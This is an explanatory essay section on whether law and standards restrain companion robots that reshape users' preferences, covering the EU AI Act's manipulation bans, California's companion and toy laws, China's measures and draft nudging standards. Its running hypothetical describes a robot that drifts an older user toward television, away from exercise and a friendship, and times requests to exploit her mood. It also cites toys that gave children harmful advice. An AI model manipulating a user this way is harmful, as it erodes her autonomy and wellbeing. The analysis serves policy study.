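**Audits** can detect problems that don't show up in a robot's own figures, provided they measure users' independence as well as their engagement. Andriella and colleagues recommend regular audits of a robot's behaviour and user models, with help from experts in other fields where necessary. They base their recommendations on ethical arguments and research on related problems, and did not test whether any of these measures stops a robot from changing its user's preferences.

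A company with robots already in people's homes could run such a test much more cheaply than university researchers. It could ask 800 users, enough to detect a small effect, for permission to pause suggestions for a randomly chosen half of them. Someone independent could measure what both groups want before and after the pause. The company would also learn whether users go out more when the robot stops making suggestions, a result that might hurt sales.

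## What does the law say about robots that shape preferences?

A company has little reason to run a test that might hurt its sales unless the law requires it. The laws closest to Ada's case deal with manipulation, emotional dependence and children's toys. None of them prohibits merely changing what someone wants.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI. Two of the bans concern manipulation and have applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. A company that violates either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's definition of an AI system does not exclude systems with bodies, so it covers a companion robot that learns about its user.

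Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may sell or use an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise would not have.
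4. This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Freshfields stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

Suppose Ada lives in the European Union and has the drifting robot, which offers more and more television because she accepts it. The robot switches the screen on in plain view and tells her nothing false, so it is hard to call its technique subliminal or deceptive. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, so the robot's maker could not escape it just by saying the drift was an accident. The maker could still argue that offering people what they usually accept is not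 a manipulative technique.

Distortion of behaviour is easier to show. In the earlier calculation, Ada walked on 73 evenings out of 100 when both options were equally easy, but on only 38 when the robot had the screen ready. A court could reasonably call that difference material if someone could prove how often she would have walked had both options been equally easy.

The condition about informed decisions is probably the one that protects the maker. Ada knows what a walk and television are, and she can say no. A robot that lied to her about the weather would directly impair her decision, whereas the drifting robot only makes one choice more convenient.

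It is also unclear whether Ada suffers significant harm. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention harm to health and finances, including harm that builds up over time. A winter without exercise might count if it left her unable to manage the hill. Losing touch with a neighbour might count if it made her ill, but a court would be less likely to accept the lost friendship alone. Overall, the drifting robot is probably lawful.

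Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It does not require a hidden technique or an impaired decision. The ban would fit a robot that had learned that people with dementia agree to almost anything late in the evening. It fits Ada's case less well, because a robot that has learned to ask just after her daughter's call is exploiting her mood, which has little to do with her age.

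An earlier draft might have helped her more. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to include "known or predicted personality traits" among the vulnerabilities, but the final Act leaves them out. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) had wanted to widen the phrase to psychological traits in general, including how suggestible people are and how easily a change in the way options are presented sways them. A companion robot's user model may contain this information.

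### Should the law protect preferences?

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman objected that the Parliament's draft of the Act covered only distorted behaviour. A system could change someone's preferences without immediately affecting what she does, and harmful behaviour might follow much later. They proposed that the Act expressly prohibit systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" preferences.

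The final Act sets no time limit between the technique and the harm, so the delay alone does not put a system beyond its reach. The more serious gap is in the condition about informed decisions. By April, Ada likes television, knows what is on and chooses to watch it. Nothing impairs her decision at that point, and each of the decisions that formed her taste over the winter was trivial. If the robot changed her thoroughly enough, a court might not find any evening on which it impaired her judgement.

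Franklin and colleagues also suggested two readings of the Act that would narrow this gap without a new ban. The first uses Bermúdez and colleagues' definition of subliminal techniques, which covers influence whose workings or effects a person is likely to remain unaware of. The second counts a decision as informed only if the person understands how far the AI is influencing it. Ada does not understand this, so both readings would help her. They would also make many ordinary recommendation feeds suspect, since few people know how those work, but most would still fall outside the ban because of the conditions about distortion and harm.

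One objection to the proposed ban is that preferences are hard to prove in court. Ada's lawyer would have to show what she wanted in October, what she wants in April, and what she would have wanted in April without the robot. The fullest record of her earlier tastes is the user model, which belongs to the defendant and may be wrong. Courts do judge states of mind, such as whether someone meant to deceive, but they seldom have to work out what a person would have come to want if her circumstances had been different.

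A regulator would have an easier task than Ada. If a company ran the randomised pause described earlier, the difference between the two groups would be evidence about the product, even if nobody could say which individuals it had changed. The Act's ban on manipulation already covers groups as well as individuals, so a law on preferences could do the same.

The other reply is that a ban could cover teaching and therapy, which often aim to change what people want. The proposal uses Franklin's usual broad definition of a preference, so a robot that gets a child to enjoy reading changes a preference. The words "manipulate or distort" are meant to exclude such cases, but whether they do depends on how manipulation is defined, which is disputed. The word "purposefully" would probably also make the ban miss the side effect that Franklin and Ashton had warned about, since nobody intended the drifting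 robot to change Ada.

The Parliament's draft exempted approved therapeutic treatments from the ban on subliminal techniques if the patient had specifically consented to them. Franklin and colleagues feared that companies would claim the exemption by mentioning therapy in their terms of service, and recommended a licensing system for therapeutic AI. The final article contains no such exemption, but under the recitals the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation. This could cover a robot prescribed after a heart attack, but would not easily cover a companion robot sold for general well-being.

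### Rules for companions and toys

Several newer laws deal with AI companions. Legislators mostly wrote them with chatbots in mind, so whether they cover a robot depends on their definitions.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover physical robots? | Does it limit adaptation? | Does it address emotional dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if they converse and can sustain a relationship | No | No |
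| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed; main duties start in July 2027 | Same as SB 243 | Partly, for children | Yes, for children |
| California, SB 867 | Signed; bans sales from January 2027 until 2031 | Yes, toys for under-16s that contain a companion chatbot | Bans the toys altogether | Bans the toys altogether |
| China, interim measures on human-like interaction | In force since 15 July 2026 | Not mentioned, but their conversation probably counts | Bans excessive catering to users | Yes, for all ages |

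California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs. The definition applies whether or not the system has a body. It excludes voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotional responses. A talking companion like Ada's would therefore count as a companion chatbot.

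Even if the law applied, it would do little for her. The company must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and it must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. Few owners of a robot shaped like a desk lamp would think otherwise. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law uses the word "adaptive" to help define the product, but none of its duties limit how the product adapts to an adult.

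Adam's Law goes much further for children. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks or claiming to have emotions. By default, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the companion may not carry earlier conversations over into later ones. Only a parent can change these settings.

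The limit on memory comes closest to a rule about personalisation, but it has an exception for information needed to "enable user preferences". The legislators may have meant only settings such as a preferred language, but a company could try to read the phrase as permission to keep a user model, which would defeat much of the limit's purpose. The law also lets a companion store conversations so that users aged 16 and 17 can resume them, as long as the company does not use them to build a lasting profile.

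Older users might incidentally benefit from Adam's Law, because a company that chooses not to determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. The maker of Ada's robot would probably avoid this by establishing that she is an adult, since a companion that forgets her every evening would be hard to sell.

The law also requires companies to assess risks to children before releasing a companion and to submit to independent audits. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe the law as the only American companion law with both requirements. But companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of social robots, need no audit until 2032. The harms that companies must assess include severe psychological harm, but a child's gradual loss of interest in friends might not qualify.

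California has decided to ban companion chatbots from toys temporarily. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), prohibits making or selling a toy that includes one, and defines a toy as a physical product intended for play by children under 16. Families can keep the toys they already own. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, said the pause would give lawmakers time to update the rules, and reported that the Assembly had passed the bill by 74 votes to 1. *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) still described the pause as something to come on 2 December.

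The case for the ban rested mainly on safety. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill cited toys that gave children sexual advice and told them where to find knives, along with a teenager's suicide after a relationship with a chatbot. A toy that avoided these topics but made a child less interested in other children would still be illegal until 2031, because the ban covers the whole product. If the ban then lapses as planned, the toy would have to comply with Adam's Law. A maker might try to avoid the ban by selling the same robot as a family learning aid instead of a toy.

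China's measures come closest to Ada's problem. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to get users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests, or design a service to replace real social contact. If Ada lost her friendship with her neighbour because of the drifting robot, a Chinese regulator would have a rule that describes the harm, but would still have to decide how much catering is excessive.

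Providers must also remind users who show signs of dependence that they are dealing with AI, and give older users guidance on healthy use. Minors may not have virtual family members or partners. The measures exclude learning services that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so a robot that only teaches reading would usually fall outside them.

The fines are small. A violation that harms someone's life or health can bring a fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins. That is roughly what 63 ElliQ subscribers pay in a year. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which a company would have more reason to fear.

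The measures cover text, images, audio, video and other formats but do not mention robots. China has a separate new system of standards for humanoid robots, which *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes as concerned with physical safety and responsibility in real spaces. A humanoid companion such as UBTech's U1 would therefore probably have to follow one set of rules for what it says and another for how it moves.

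A robot can influence people without words. Casio's Moflin does not understand speech, so it has no "natural language interface" and falls outside California's definition. It imitates a pet rather than a person, which probably puts it outside the Chinese measures too. If the sad robot in the earlier comparison only sighed and drooped when Ada put her coat on, the companion laws might not apply to it, even though it would put more pressure on her than many chatbots do.

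### Technical standards

Engineering standards are usually voluntary, but they can address details that a statute leaves out. The British Standards Institution's *Robots and robotic devices* (BS 8611, 2023), which replaced a 2016 edition, gives guidance on identifying and reducing the ethical hazards of robots throughout their working lives. These hazards include psychological and social ones as well as physical ones. A designer who followed the standard would have good reason to list the loss of Ada's friendship as a hazard before selling the robot.

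A standard specifically on nudging is taking much longer. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people without forbidding anything, such as having the screen on at seven o'clock. The engineering association IEEE approved a project to write such a standard, P7008, in June 2017. More than nine years later, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* is still a draft. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, also have a draft on nudging with AI, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which contains definitions, guidelines and examples of use.

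P7008 describes robots like Ada's unusually well. *Wanted*, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's call for experts to work on the project, mentions systems that choose whom to nudge, tailor their methods to the person and learn from what works. The project's current scope refers to systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means". Like the AI Act, this wording mentions behaviour but not preferences.

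Under the draft's scope, organisations would have to provide documentary evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. If this included a dated record of what the robot had learned about Ada and how its suggestions had changed, her lawyer would no longer have to reconstruct what happened in October from memory.
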